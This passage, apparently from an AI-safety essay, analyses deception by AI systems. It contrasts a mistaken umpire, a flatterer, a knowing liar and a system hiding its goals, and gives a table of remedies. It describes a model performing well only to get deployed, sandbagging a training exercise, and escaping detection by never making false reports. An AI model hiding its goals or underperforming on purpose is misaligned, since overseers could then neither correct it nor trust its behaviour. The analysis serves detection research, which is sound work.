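A system can hide its goals under any training signal, including one that doesn't depend on the system's beliefs. Suppose a developer trains models on mathematics problems and rewards each answer that a program marks correct. One model solves the problems because training has made that its goal. Another solves them because it expects the developer to deploy successful models, and it wants to be deployed for reasons of its own. If both solve 950 problems in 1,000, they receive the same reward.

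The argument about belief-scored signals gives no reason to expect the second model. The developer's false belief about the model's goals does not affect the reward, so the belief gives training no basis for favouring that model over the first. Comparing copies trained on approval and on correctness helped to identify selection in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it would reveal nothing here. The model may even accept a lower reward on some tasks. Another commenter points out that a system with hidden goals might deliberately do badly at an exercise meant to train it to trick its monitors.

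Whether an outcome-based definition covers this model depends on whose benefit counts. Kenton and colleagues' first reading, based on reward, excludes it because the developer's belief brings no reward. Their second, based on the system's apparent objective, includes it. But to apply the second reading, a tester must work out the system's aim, which the system is hiding. The usual record of outputs, listeners' beliefs and rewards may contain no false statement.

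Rewarding accurate beliefs would not solve the problem either. The developer would have to score beliefs about the model's goals against the truth, and nobody has a reliable record of those goals.

### Four cases and their remedies

The table compares four cases under the three criteria. It uses the weakest version of the credence criterion, which requires only that the speaker not believe what it conveys. Self-awareness means situational awareness.

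| Case | Systematic false beliefs that benefit the speaker? | Credence differs from what it conveys? | Self-aware? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken umpire | No | No | Not about the mistake | Better observation and stated uncertainty |
| Self-convinced flatterer | Yes | No | Not required | A reward that depends on the facts, and retraining on verified cases |
| Knowing liar | Yes | Yes | Not required | A reward that depends on the facts, plus lie detection |
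| System hiding its goals | Yes, if its own objective counts as a benefit | Yes | Usually required | Study of its training history, tests without apparent oversight, and limits on what it can do |

The umpire needs a better view of the ball. Changing what the umpire gains from a call would make no difference, because the gain did not cause the mistake.

Both the liar and the flatterer arise because training rewards false reports, so in either case the developer has to change the reward. With a liar, the developer may also be able to recover the truth with a probe or with questions asked away from the user, because the liar still knows it. A flatterer has no hidden truth to recover, so someone must check its work independently. Lie detection alone would miss the flatterer's false reports, and penalizing detected lies during training could turn liars into flatterers.

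A better reward may not remove a hidden goal, because the system already behaves as the reward requires. Apollo Research therefore recommends studying how the system developed, including its training data and earlier versions, instead of only testing the finished model. An earlier version may not yet have learned to hide its goals. Controls that would reliably catch misbehaviour could also keep such a system behaving as its designers intend, though Apollo Research warns that this might be fragile.

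A developer who finds false reports can often tell which of the first three cases applies. If the errors lower the score about as often as they raise it, the system is probably mistaken. If they mostly raise it, the developer can ask the system to bet on its own reports, or show it proof of a failure and see whether the report changes. But a system that is hiding its goals may never make a false report during training, so a developer who investigates only after finding one could miss that system.
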